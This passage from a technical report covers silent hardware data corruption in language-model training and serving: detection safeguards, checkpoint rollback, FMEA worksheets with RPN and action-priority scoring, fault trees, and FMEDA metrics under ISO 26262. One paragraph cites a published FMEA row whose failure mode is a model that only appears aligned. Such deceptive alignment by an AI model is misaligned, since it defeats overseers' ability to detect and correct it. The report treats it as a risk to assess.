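| LLMFT | 13.5% / 5.6% | 0.017 / 0.022 | 0.094 / 0.105 |
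| Update monitor | 12.1% / 11.2% | 0.011 / 0.014 | 0.005 / 0.004 |
| *TrainSDC* | 1.7% / 6.8% | Almost none | 0.0006 / 0.0006 |

Simple alarms kept training from diverging under the heaviest faults but hardly helped with smaller ones. The update monitor did much better under heavy faults, probably because those faults caused larger updates.

*TrainSDC* had the best results, but its designers also chose the faults used to test it. They used only transient faults and injected none while a step was being repeated. The update monitor slowed training by 11 to 12% in these tests and by about 1% in its original study, so the slowdown depends heavily on the implementation and the training setup.

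### Safeguards for deployed models

A deployed model has no gradients or weight updates to monitor, and users expect quick answers. One safeguard that adds little overhead limits the range of activations. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. FT-ClipAct replaces unbounded activation functions with versions that have an upper limit. Ranger records the normal range of values in advance and cuts off anything outside it.

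If the normal range is −20 to 20, limiting activations to that range turns a corrupted value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ into 20. The result is still wrong, but it no longer overwhelms every other number in the next product. An error that changes 0.5 to 1.0 is not caught, because both values are within the range. Engineers have to set the range wide enough for rare but correct values, or the limit will make answers worse on healthy hardware. They also need a separate check for NaNs, because comparing a NaN with a limit does not show that it is out of range.

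Range limits don't repair a corrupted weight. To repair one, operators can hash the weights when they load the model, recompute the hash at intervals and reload the model if the hash changes. Each check has to read every weight. A model with 7 billion bfloat16 weights is 14 GB, so a GPU that reads 3 TB per second needs about 4.7 milliseconds to read them.

In the earlier example of a server with a wrong weight, users received 2,000 extra bad answers a day. With an hourly check, the weight would stay wrong for half an hour on average, causing about 42 extra bad answers. The reference hash should come from a copy that operators know to be correct, because a hash of weights that were already wrong would match at every check. Hashing the weights also does not detect errors in computation.

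Duplicate hardware can catch those errors. Tedeschi and colleagues designed an accelerator for satellites, where radiation causes far more transient faults than on the ground. The chip can split its arithmetic units into two halves that do the same work at slightly different times, so that one disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If the results differ, the hardware recovers and continues. The chip also has three copies of its small controller, which allows a majority vote, and ECC protects the memory interface.

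In simulations with injected faults, this duplication mode reduced faulty executions by 96%, but it also reduced throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. Because the two halves normally share the work, the design needs only 15% more chip area, while a complete second copy would at least double the area. For less critical tasks, the satellite can switch off duplication and lose only about 5% of throughput on a typical operation.

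Operators of language models could get a similar check by sending the same request to two servers, at roughly twice the cost. The servers would need to produce identical bits on healthy hardware, or small rounding differences could look like faults. If the results differed, operators would also need a third result to tell which server was right.

### Files, checkpoints and rollback

A file checksum is a short number that a program computes when it saves a file and checks when it reads the file again. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random changes. A matching checksum shows that the file still contains what the program wrote, but not that the program wrote the right numbers.

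A checksum can't detect errors that occurred before it was computed, which matters most for checkpoints. Suppose a training program saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. A GPU makes a harmful error at step 9,700, and engineers notice a loss spike at step 10,200. The checkpoint from step 10,000 has a valid checksum but contains damaged weights. Engineers have to return to step 9,500 and repeat 700 steps, which takes almost two hours at ten seconds per step. If they kept only the latest checkpoint, they have no clean copy.

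Engineers may not know when an error occurred. If training is deterministic, they can replay the steps from an older, trusted checkpoint on healthy machines, as in SDCHunter's diagnosis. Suppose the error occurred between the checkpoints at steps 9,500 and 10,000. The replayed weights and optimizer state will match the saved ones exactly at step 9,500 but not at step 10,000, so the checkpoint from step 9,500 is the last clean one. Detecting errors quickly shortens the search and reduces the number of steps to repeat. If the program catches an error before updating the weights, it has to repeat only one step.

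Engineers can also compare checksums of the weights and optimizer state across data-parallel workers, which should all hold the same values. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports that Elsen and colleagues recommend combining this check with deterministic training. The check detects a worker whose copy has changed, but not a wrong gradient that averaging has already spread to every worker.

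### Coverage and cost

The costs below come from different models, machines and kinds of fault, so the order of the rows is not a ranking.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it can miss | Cost and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | Main transformer operations in training | Operations without a check or outside the sample; the same error twice | 0.86% in production, with sampling |
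| SpareTrain (Park and colleagues) | All training operations | The same error twice; wrong inputs | 3–14% on up to 32 GPUs |
| *TrainSDC* | Queries, keys and the residual stream; limits harm from gradient errors | Small errors elsewhere in the forward pass | 1.65% and 6.76% on two small models, six GPUs |
| Update monitor | Unusually large weight updates | Small errors that build up slowly | About 1% on one GPU; 11–12% in *TrainSDC*'s tests |
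| NaN and infinity check | Infinite or undefined loss | All finite errors | Almost none in *TrainSDC*'s tests |
| Range limits | Extreme activations | Errors within the normal range | One comparison per value |
| Weight hash and reload | Weights that change after loading | Computation errors; weights wrong from the start | One pass over the weights per check |
| Duplicate hardware (Tedeschi and colleagues) | Arithmetic in a satellite accelerator | The same error in both halves | 48% lower throughput, 15% more chip area |
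| File checksum | Changes to a saved file | Values that were wrong when saved | One pass over the file |
| Checkpoint rollback | Repairs damage after detection | Damage already in every saved checkpoint | All steps since the last clean checkpoint |

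## How is an FMEA of a neural network carried out?

Each safeguard leaves gaps, and few operators can run them all. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can help operators decide which gaps to close first. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), applies to hardware, software and human procedures in any combination, so one analysis can include a GPU, the training program and the engineers who respond to alarms.

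The US military introduced FMEA in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). Suppliers later had to prepare separate FMEAs for American and German carmakers. To end this duplication, the industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook in 2019 with detailed tables for scoring risks.

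### The procedure

The joint handbook has seven steps, which VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists as preparation, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimization and documentation. For a neural network, the work could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers set the boundary of the analysis and state what the system should do.
2. They divide the system into items, such as memory, arithmetic units and files, and give each item a function.
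3. For each item, they list the failure modes, meaning the ways it could fail to perform its function. A matrix unit might return a wrong product or stop responding.
4. They trace the effects of each failure mode, first locally (one activation is wrong) and then for the system (the finished model is less accurate).
5. They name the likely causes and the existing controls. Some controls prevent a failure, such as testing new GPUs, and others detect it, such as a checksum test.
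6. They score how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how likely the controls are to miss it.
7. They choose actions for the most important rows, each with a responsible person and a date.
8. After each action they score the row again, and they update the worksheet when the hardware, software or model changes.

The first step needs particular care because a language model gives wrong answers even on healthy hardware. If its stated function is to answer correctly, the analysis will mix hardware faults with the model's ordinary mistakes. A better function is to give the answer that the same model would give on healthy hardware. For training, engineers could require the finished model to score as well as models trained without faults, within the usual variation between runs.

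Whether something is a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the analysis. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the handbook's example of a car window motor. A plastic part bends (the cause), the motor's switching system sometimes connects the wrong coils (the failure mode), and the motor turns too slowly (the effect). In a GPU, a slow wire (the cause) may make a matrix unit return a wrong product (the failure mode), which makes a gradient wrong (the effect). An engineer who analyses the whole training job would call the wrong product a cause.

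Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the failure modes. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an inference chip, says occasional bit flips are very unlikely to noticeably affect a transformer's output, and its matrix units have no conventional error correction. *V-ABFT* (2026), which proposes a checksum test, calls flips in the exponent catastrophic. The two judgements are compatible if the FMEA lists exponent flips separately from other bit flips.

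*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) flipped random bits in an image generator and compared its pictures with fault-free ones. With a fault in one memory word out of a hundred, flips in the lowest mantissa bits left the similarity near 27 decibels, while flips in the sign and exponent bits reduced it to below 10, a squared error about 50 times as large. A worksheet should therefore have separate rows for small and extreme errors wherever an item can produce both.

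### A worksheet for a language model

Suppose a company trains a language model on 2,000 GPUs and then uses it to answer customers' questions about its products. The company uses ECC memory and tests new GPUs before use. During training, it runs checksum tests on a sample of matrix products in the feed-forward network and checks the loss for spikes, NaNs and infinite values. It stores a checksum with every file and hashes the deployed model's weights every hour. The FMEA entries for this hypothetical company follow the evidence on deployed models, training and safeguards.

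| Item | Failure mode | Effect | Existing control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory (service) | A weight changes after loading | Every request uses the wrong weight | ECC; hourly hash and reload | Errors that ECC misses can last up to an hour |
| Matrix unit (training) | It sometimes returns a wrong product | Wrong activations and gradients may damage the model | Tests of new GPUs; sampled checksum tests | Errors outside the sample |
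| Query and key computation (training) | It returns wrong queries or keys | Attention uses the wrong tokens, and the weights adapt to the error | Loss-spike monitor | The loss hardly changes |
| Gradient exchange (training) | The sum of the workers' gradients is wrong | All workers make the same wrong update | Error checks on network links | Link checks do not cover the addition, and all copies of the model still match |
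| Optimizer state (training) | Adam's average of squared gradients becomes far too large | The affected weights almost stop changing | NaN and infinity check | Finite errors pass the check |
| Checkpoint file (training) | It contains weights that were wrong before saving | A restart restores the damage | File checksum | The checksum matches the wrong weights |
| Stored training data | Some characters change | The model trains on a few wrong tokens | Storage error correction; file checksum | Text that was wrong before the checksum |
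| Inference cache (service) | A stored key or value is wrong | The rest of one answer may be wrong | ECC | A wrongly computed value gets valid check bits |

If the model were a mixture of experts, the company would add a row for the router, since an error there can send tokens to the wrong experts.

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. Production incidents support the matrix-unit row, but the query and key row depends on fault injection in small models. The training data row has the weakest support, because the main fault-injection studies corrupted computations, not text. A few wrong characters in a very large dataset probably do little harm, though nobody seems to have measured this for hardware errors.

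### Scores and the risk priority number

Each row gets three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and 10 typically means danger to life. Occurrence measures how often the cause arises. Detection measures how likely the controls are to miss the problem, so 1 means almost certain detection and 10 means almost none. The traditional risk priority number (RPN) is their product:

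RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and engineers deal with the highest numbers first.

The scores below are illustrative. A severity score of 7 means a damaged model enters service unnoticed, 6 means the company has to repeat weeks of training, 5 means the model is slightly worse or gives wrong answers for about an hour, 3 means a few answers are wrong, and 2 means hardly anything changes. An occurrence score of 6 means about once in three months, 5 once in six months, 4 once a year, 3 once in one to three years, and 2 once in three to five years.

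| Item | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key computation | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 | High |
| Matrix unit | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 | High |
| Checkpoint file | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 | Medium |
| Gradient exchange | 7 | 3 | 7 | 147 | Medium |
| Inference cache | 3 | 5 | 9 | 135 | Low |
| Optimizer state | 5 | 3 | 7 | 105 | Low |
| Weight memory | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 | Low |
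| Stored training data | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Low |

The RPN gives all three scores equal weight, which is a well-known flaw. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, ranking below a moderate nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Multiplying the scores also treats them as quantities, although they are only ranks. On the occurrence scale used here, from a textbook table reproduced by the University of Idaho, 4 means once a year and 8 means once a week. Raising the score from 4 to 8 doubles the RPN, but the failure happens 52 times as often.

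### What action priority changes

The joint handbook replaces the RPN with an action priority of High, Medium or Low. Engineers look up the priority in a table that gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A High priority requires an action or a written justification for doing nothing, a Medium priority should have one of these, and a Low priority requires neither.

Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. One has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 2, and its action priority is High. The other has scores of 2, 6 and 10, and its priority is Low, because customers would hardly notice the effect.

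The table does not solve every such problem. In Barsalou's version, 10/2/2 and 4/4/4 are both rated Low, so the potentially fatal failure still gets no special attention. It would have received attention under earlier practice, which required it for every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). A company that adopts action priority would do well to keep that rule.

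Action priority can also reduce the work. Many customers demand action on every RPN above a threshold such as 100, although experts advise against thresholds. In the example, a threshold of 100 would require action on six rows, while only two have a High priority. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that 32% had a High priority and 51% had an RPN of at least 100. About 53% had a High or Medium priority, so action priority did not reduce the work when Medium rows were also counted.

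### Acting and scoring again

In the example, the company would start with the query and key computation. It could run this computation twice and compare the results, as *TrainSDC* proposes. Because a defective unit might make the same error twice, the new detection score should be 3 rather than 1. The RPN falls from 315 to 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, and the action priority falls from High to Medium.

The severity score stays at 7 because, as Barsalou explains, better prevention or detection does not make a failure less serious when it happens. Reducing severity normally requires a different design. The occurrence score also stays the same at first, because the GPUs are as defective as before. If the company removes each GPU after its first confirmed error, occurrence might fall to 3, which would make the priority Low.

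The deployed model needs other controls. The blog post *Silent Data Corruption Meets Stochastic Software* (tianpan.co, 2026) suggests sending each server fixed test prompts with the same random choices every time. The company could compare the answers with those from healthy servers of the same type. This should reveal a changed weight if the change affects any test answer, but would often miss an intermittent fault. The detection score for weight memory might therefore improve while the score for the inference cache stays at 9.

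### How silent faults distort the scores

For the most severe failures, the detection score alone can determine the action priority. With a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, the priority is Low for detection scores up to 4, Medium for 5 and 6, and High from 7. A low detection score is reasonable when the hardware reports the fault, as with an uncorrectable memory error. Silent faults, however, can go unnoticed for long periods (Meta, 2025). If an engineer gives such a fault a detection score of 2 without measurements, its row may be missing from the list of actions.

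A control's detection score also depends on which faults are still present. At ByteDance, the vendor's diagnostics did much worse once screening had removed the faults that were easy to detect. The same test might therefore be scored 4 before deployment and 8 afterwards.

The usual detection score mainly rates tests that engineers run before release. A supplement to the method, FMEA for monitoring and system response, separately rates how often a fault occurs and how well the system monitors itself. AIAG (2019) announced the supplement, and Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, connects it with functional safety (the avoidance of harm from malfunctioning electronics). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), the American car industry's FMEA standard, also includes it. The supplement suits GPUs better than a test-based score because half of ByteDance's cases first appeared after more than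 two months in service.

Occurrence scores have the opposite weakness, because they depend on what someone has detected even though they appear objective. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) note that operators of large CPU fleets have published no rate of corrupted program runs. ByteDance's count for GPUs partly fills this gap, but most of those incidents were invisible without AEGIS. With 10,000 GPUs, the full count gives an incident about every eight days and an occurrence score of 8. Counting only the incidents that were visible without AEGIS gives one about every seven weeks and a score of 6 or 7.

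A new detector can thus raise the occurrence score even when the hardware has not changed. Suppose the company records few incidents and scores the matrix unit 7/6/9. It then installs a good detector, finds many more incidents and changes the scores to 7/8/3. The RPN falls from 378 to 168, but the action priority is High both times. Anyone who compared only the occurrence scores, which rose from 6 to 8, would conclude that the hardware had deteriorated.

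The occurrence score also depends on the unit of analysis. At ByteDance's rate, an average GPU has one incident in about 220 years, which gives a score of 1. The action priority table rates every failure with that score as Low, even if its severity and detection scores are both 10. Silent corruption would therefore require action in an analysis of the cluster but not in an analysis of one GPU. For training, the cluster is the right unit because one faulty GPU can affect the whole model.

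Textbooks also define occurrence scores differently. In the University of Idaho's comparison, a score of 5 means one failure in 500 events according to one author and one in 10,000 according to another. A worksheet should state which scale it uses and how many devices and hours it covers.

Severity scales can mislead too. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives the lowest score to a failure that customers will probably not notice. That works for a scratch on a door, but a language model's wrong answer may do harm because it looks normal. Engineers should therefore score what could happen if the user believes the answer.

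### Published FMEAs of AI systems

Published examples mostly analyse how AI systems behave. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) presents an FMEA with 12 failure modes, including invented facts, overconfidence, unsafe actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and agents reinforcing one another's errors. It lists typical causes, detection signals and controls for each mode, but no numerical scores. One mode concerns corrupted memory, which here means misleading notes that an agent has stored, not flipped bits. Hardware corruption is not among the modes, although it could cause several of them.

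Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give a single example row of an FMEA table. The item is the training method meant to align a model with human wishes, and the failure mode is a model that only appears to be aligned. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low. Silent corruption is similarly hard to score, but engineers can confirm a hardware fault by replay.

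Two other papers deal more directly with hardware. *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019) describes FMEDA, the version of FMEA that includes failure rates, as a requirement for chips in safety-critical products and discusses how fault injection can supply the data for this analysis. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) cites a component failure analysis of bit flips in programmable chips. Neither paper traces a fault through a language model's training to the answers its users receive.

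As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an FMEA of hardware faults in a language model, though operators may have internal ones. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by importance, among the methods that are uncommon or entirely new in AI. Other recent publications, such as *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026), describe using a language model to help engineers write an FMEA for another product.

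*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), about the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, argues that a fault in a machine learning component can only cause a wrong output for some input. It concludes that existing methods of failure analysis should apply, since most software fails in the same way. This is a good reason to use FMEA, but the worksheet needs more specific failure modes than "wrong output". Meaningless text and a plausible wrong number have different severity and detection scores, and a fault during training can still affect the model's outputs long after the GPU has been removed.

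### Combined failures

An FMEA examines one failure mode at a time, and Barsalou lists this among its weaknesses. In practice, a damaged model usually reaches users only if several things go wrong. A fault tree can describe such combinations. Engineers start with an undesired event and work backwards to its causes, which they connect with AND and OR. In the example, a damaged model enters service if:

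- a fault in the matrix units OR the query and key computation OR the gradient exchange damages the weights,
- AND the checks during training miss the damage,
- AND the tests before release miss it.

Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations that lead to the event. This tree has three, one for each kind of fault, and all three include both missed detections. Better release tests would therefore help against every fault in the tree, which is hard to see from separate rows of a worksheet.

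A fault tree can understate the risk if engineers assume that its events are independent. Suppose the training checks miss 20% of damaging faults and the release tests miss 50%. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of damaging faults get past both. But both may miss the same faults, such as those that cause small errors, and then as many as 20% could get past. Pan and colleagues warn against the same assumption when AI agents check one another's work, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

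Some accidents happen even when every part performs its stated function. Younus and colleagues report that FMEAs often miss unexpected interactions between components. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses this by describing a system as control loops, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback. Analysts then look for controller actions that would be unsafe in some situation.

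The GPU at ByteDance that failed again a month after a reboot shows how STPA could help. The operators' goal is to keep defective GPUs out of the cluster, their control action is to return a GPU to service, and their feedback is an offline test. The reboot worked and the GPU passed the tests, but returning it to service was still unsafe because the tests could not reproduce an intermittent fault. An FMEA might list the defect and the weak test, but STPA leads analysts to ask what feedback the operators need before they return a GPU to service. STPA does not show how often the problem occurs, so it would complement an FMEA, not replace it.

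Younus and colleagues also describe FMEA as prone to analysts' bias and unreliable for new technologies that have no history of failures. Fault-injection studies provide part of that history by showing what an error does, but they are much less useful for occurrence scores because the researchers choose how often to inject errors.

### Severity when the model has many uses

A general-purpose model has no single severity scale, because the same wrong answer may be harmless in one application and dangerous in another. Pan and colleagues observe that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so an average severity would describe neither kind well. The usual solution is to prepare a separate FMEA for each application.

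Suppose a hospital uses the company's model to copy drug doses from doctors' notes into patient records. The hardware and its faults are the same, but a wrong number could now injure a patient. If the severity of a wrong value in the inference cache rises from 3 to 9, the RPN rises from 135 to 405 and the action priority from Low to High. Weight memory stays at Low even with a severity of 9, because its occurrence and detection scores are 2 and 4. The older rule for severities of 9 and 10 would still require the hospital to examine the weight memory row.

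Separate FMEAs require information that no single organization has. The hospital knows what a wrong dose could do but not how often the GPUs fail, and the model's provider is in the opposite position. Car manufacturers have the same problem with their suppliers, and the joint handbook calls for customers and suppliers to work out the failure effects together. A model provider could fill in the rows up to the model's output, including how often and how a fault changes answers, and leave the severity scores to each customer.

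Providers would first need data from chip makers on how their chips respond to hardware disturbances. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), safety standards require engineers to characterize a device's failure modes, but vendors of small inference chips do not generally publish these data.

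## How are failure rates added to the analysis?

The scores in an FMEA are ranks, so engineers can't add them up or compare the total with a limit. Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) replaces them with failure rates. For each part of a chip, engineers calculate

residual rate = raw failure rate × share of faults not masked × share that safeguards miss.

Suppose the arithmetic units have a raw rate of 100 FIT, the network masks 95% of the faults, and a checksum test catches 90% of the rest. The residual rate is 100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 FIT.

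The raw rate counts every random hardware fault, harmful or not. Engineers can estimate it from handbooks such as IEC 62380, whose formulas use data such as the number of transistors, according to *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* by Nabil, Saied and colleagues. The last factor comes from diagnostic coverage, the share of a part's dangerous faults that a safeguard detects or controls. A safeguard with 90% coverage misses 10% of those faults. The calculation excludes design bugs because they aren't random.

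### The hardware metrics of ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, sets targets for these calculations. It gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Likhopoy, Park and colleagues explain in *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC* that the level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could still control it.

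The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that cannot cause a dangerous failure on its own:

single-point fault metric = 1 − residual rate / total raw rate.

Here the residual rate includes faults in parts without any safeguard as well as faults that a safeguard misses.

The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm alone but stay hidden until a second fault occurs:

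latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total raw rate − residual rate).

A broken alarm circuit is a typical latent fault. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* distinguishes it from a fault in the active part of a safeguard, which can be dangerous on its own. For example, a defective ECC circuit might change a word that was already correct.

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average chance per hour, over the vehicle's life, that such failures cause a dangerous event. It includes combinations of faults, and engineers usually express it in FIT. The industry presentation *Making Autonomous Cars Safe* lists these targets:

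| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10 FIT |

ISO (2018) published the current second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018. ISO plans to open a vote on the draft third edition of the hardware part on 14 October 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence.

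### An accelerator with 520 FIT

An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, designed for neural networks. The numbers for this one are illustrative:

| Part | Raw rate | Masking | Coverage | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 400 FIT | Not counted | 99% | 4 FIT |
| Arithmetic | 100 FIT | 95% | None | 5 FIT |
| Control logic | 20 FIT | Not counted | 60% | 8 FIT |
| Total | 520 FIT | | | 17 FIT |

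The single-point fault metric is 1 − 17/520, or about 96.7%, which is too low for ASIL D. Control logic accounts for only 4% of the raw faults but almost half of the residual rate.

The designers then add a check that catches 90% of the unmasked arithmetic faults and raise the coverage of control logic to 99%. Arithmetic now contributes 0.5 FIT and control logic 0.2 FIT. With 4 FIT from memory, the residual rate is 4.7 FIT and the metric is about 99.1%. Neither change would have been enough alone, since better control coverage gives only 98.2% and the arithmetic check only 97.6%.

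Because the single-point fault metric is a ratio, it can improve while the chip gets worse. Doubling the original accelerator's memory would raise the residual rate from 17 to 21 FIT, but it would also raise the metric from 96.7% to 97.7%. An absolute limit on the residual rate prevents this. The improved accelerator's 4.7 FIT is below the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT, but that limit covers the whole system, including sensors, processors and brakes. *Making Autonomous Cars Safe* shows a 10 FIT budget divided into limits of 1 FIT and 0.1 FIT for individual elements, both of which the accelerator would exceed.

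It could also fail the latent fault metric. Suppose 100 of the 400 FIT in memory are permanent defects, and ECC corrects 99 FIT of them without reporting anything. The car works normally, but each defect leaves a word in which ECC can no longer correct a second wrong bit. The latent fault metric is then

1 − 99 / (520 − 4.7) ≈ 81%,

below the required 90%. If the chip reports every correction and the car replaces the bad row of memory or warns the driver, these faults are no longer latent. On a computer like Delta, which does not log corrected errors, they would stay latent.

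### Where coverage figures come from

Engineers estimate the coverage for each part, then test the estimate by fault injection. *Closing the safety Verification Loop, FMEDA-Driven Fault Simulation and Advanced Debug*, by Sagar, Garg and colleagues, describes a block of a car chip with 67,780 possible faults. Using the FMEDA, the engineers found that only 11,604 of them mattered for the part under analysis, and they simulated a sample of 7,809. This reduced the simulation time from 15 days to two.

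Likhopoy and colleagues published a complete calculation for a Samsung neural accelerator that processes video in cars. Its main safeguard is a self-test, in which the chip processes known data and compares the result with a stored checksum. The team injected permanent stuck-at faults into an emulated version of the chip. The table separates the faults that set off the alarm from those that design tools or engineers judged harmless:

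| Block | Share of failure rate | Set off the alarm | Judged harmless | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main processing units | 62.7% | 81.5% | 14.9% | 96.4% |
| Memory access | 17.9% | 51.0% | 32.9% | 83.9% |
| Third processing unit | 10.9% | 71.5% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| Peripheral logic | 6.5% | 47.0% | 34.8% | 81.8% |
| Controller | 2.0% | 5.3% | 58.1% | 63.4% |

The reported coverage, weighted by failure rate, is 91.5%, above the 90% that ASIL B requires. The self-test set off an alarm for only about 71% of the faults. The other 20 percentage points of coverage come from faults that the analysis found harmless, for example because nothing reads the faulty circuit.

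The single-point fault metric counts harmless faults in the chip's favour, so it is correct to add them to the faults the self-test caught. But the total shows little about how well the self-test works. In the controller, the self-test caught 241 of the 1,919 faults not identified as harmless, or about 13%. Some of the others may also be harmless, but the team didn't establish this.

The controller hardly affects the total because its share of the failure rate is small. Even with no coverage of the controller, the chip would score 90.2%. Samsung estimated the shares from the number of transistors, which is a reasonable way to estimate how often faults occur but ignores how much damage each one does.

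The choice of test data greatly affected how many faults the tests caught. For the third processing unit, a test from the real application caught only 38% of the faults that could have an effect, and the team needed seven rounds of changes to reach 82%. Values in the middle of the range exposed more defects than extreme values, because the chip cuts off results at the largest or smallest number it can represent, which hides small errors.

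Two safeguards together can catch more faults than their separate rates suggest. On a simple communication circuit, Nabil and colleagues tested a check that compares data after writing it, which caught 65% of faults, and a time limit, which caught 44%. If the two had missed faults independently, together they would have caught about 80%. They caught 96%, because the check mostly finds wrong data and the time limit finds circuits that stop responding. If they had tended to miss the same faults, the combined rate would have been below 80%. Engineers therefore need to measure combinations directly. This test had only 82 possible faults, so its percentages would not carry over to a large chip.

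### Do accelerators meet the targets without protection?

The main published calculations date from 2020 to 2024 and cover older or smaller chips running mostly image and speech networks. They therefore illustrate the method but do not give failure rates for current data-centre GPUs.

He and colleagues calculated failure rates for NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, from their 46 million injection experiments. They multiplied four quantities: the raw rate of one flip-flop, the number of flip-flops, the share in use at a given moment, and the share of flips that spoil the output. Their raw rate was 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops, or about 72 FIT for a chip with a million flip-flops. If 60% are in use and 10% of flips in those spoil the output, the chip's failure rate is 72 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 4.3 FIT.

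The NVDLA accelerator had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT when running Yolo, a network that detects objects in images. He and colleagues assumed a limit of 10 FIT for all the chips in a self-driving car's computer and allocated it in proportion to area. NVDLA's flip-flops would take up about 2% of the area, so their limit was 0.2 FIT. NVDLA's failure rate was almost 50 times that limit, even though Yolo masked many errors.

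This result depends strongly on the raw rate, which came from measurements on an older, 40-nanometre process. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 FIT per megabyte for a 16-nanometre process and 10 for a 7-nanometre one. At those rates, the 9.5 FIT would become about 0.8 or 0.16 FIT, and the lower figure would meet the limit. The comparison is rough because these rates cover particle strikes on flip-flops but not voltage dips, newer chips have more flip-flops, and faults in the logic between flip-flops matter more as circuits shrink.

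The Ethos-U55 is a small commercial accelerator from Arm for embedded devices. All four versions missed the ASIL D target in chip-logic simulations with more than two million faults per network. The study gives the targets as 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, but its limits per inference correspond to 1.2 to 2.7 FIT. The higher figures match its assumption that the accelerator takes up 12 to 27% of a self-driving chip with a 10 FIT limit. That share is generous for such a small accelerator, and a smaller share would make the target stricter.

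Control logic was a weak point in all of these designs. In NVDLA, the flip-flops that control a whole layer make up 11% of all flip-flops but contributed the largest part of the failure rate. A single error in one of them can disturb a large share of a layer's outputs, and when about 10% of those outputs were wrong, the final answer was correct only about 15% of the time. Protecting only these flip-flops would not be enough, because the others still exceeded 0.2 FIT on the three image classifiers tested. In the Ethos-U55, the unit that directs the flow of data was the most vulnerable. The unit that applies activation functions has almost the same area, but its errors were much less likely to change the answer. Both studies divide a failure budget by area, which is only a first estimate because it ignores these differences in vulnerability.

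*SiFI-AI* (Hoefer, Kempf and colleagues, 2023), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines two levels of simulation. The network runs as ordinary software, except for part of one layer, which runs in a detailed model of the chip. According to a commentary by SemiWiki, the team injected 1.5 million transient faults into the open-source accelerator Gemmini while it ran two image classifiers. Faults in a control signal did far more harm than faults in data. A fault in one of the first ten layers led to a wrong answer in 2 to 8% of cases.

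The 2 to 8% figure is the chance of a wrong answer after a fault has occurred. If the affected circuits had a raw rate of 100 FIT, they would produce wrong answers at a rate of 2 to 8 FIT, or at most one every 14,000 years of operation for one car. One of the commentators, Paul Cunningham of the chip-design software company Cadence, calls the 2 to 8% "way too high for a safe driving experience". He may be right, since 2 to 8 FIT could still exceed the accelerator's share of a 10 FIT budget, but the actual raw rate is needed to tell.

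### What protection costs

Duplicating the whole Ethos-U55 met the ASIL D target but roughly doubled its area. Designers can also use hardened flip-flops, which resist particle strikes but are larger. Using them in every block increased the area by about 60% and nearly met the target.

Tyagi and colleagues got better results from a mixture of duplication and hardening. They duplicated the unit that directs the data flow and the one that decodes weights, and hardened most of the other blocks. The extra area was 38% according to the study's abstract and 53% according to its results section. The first steps gave the largest reduction in silent corruption for the area they added. An extra 15% of area reduced it to about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per inference, but reaching the target of about 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ took roughly another 30%.

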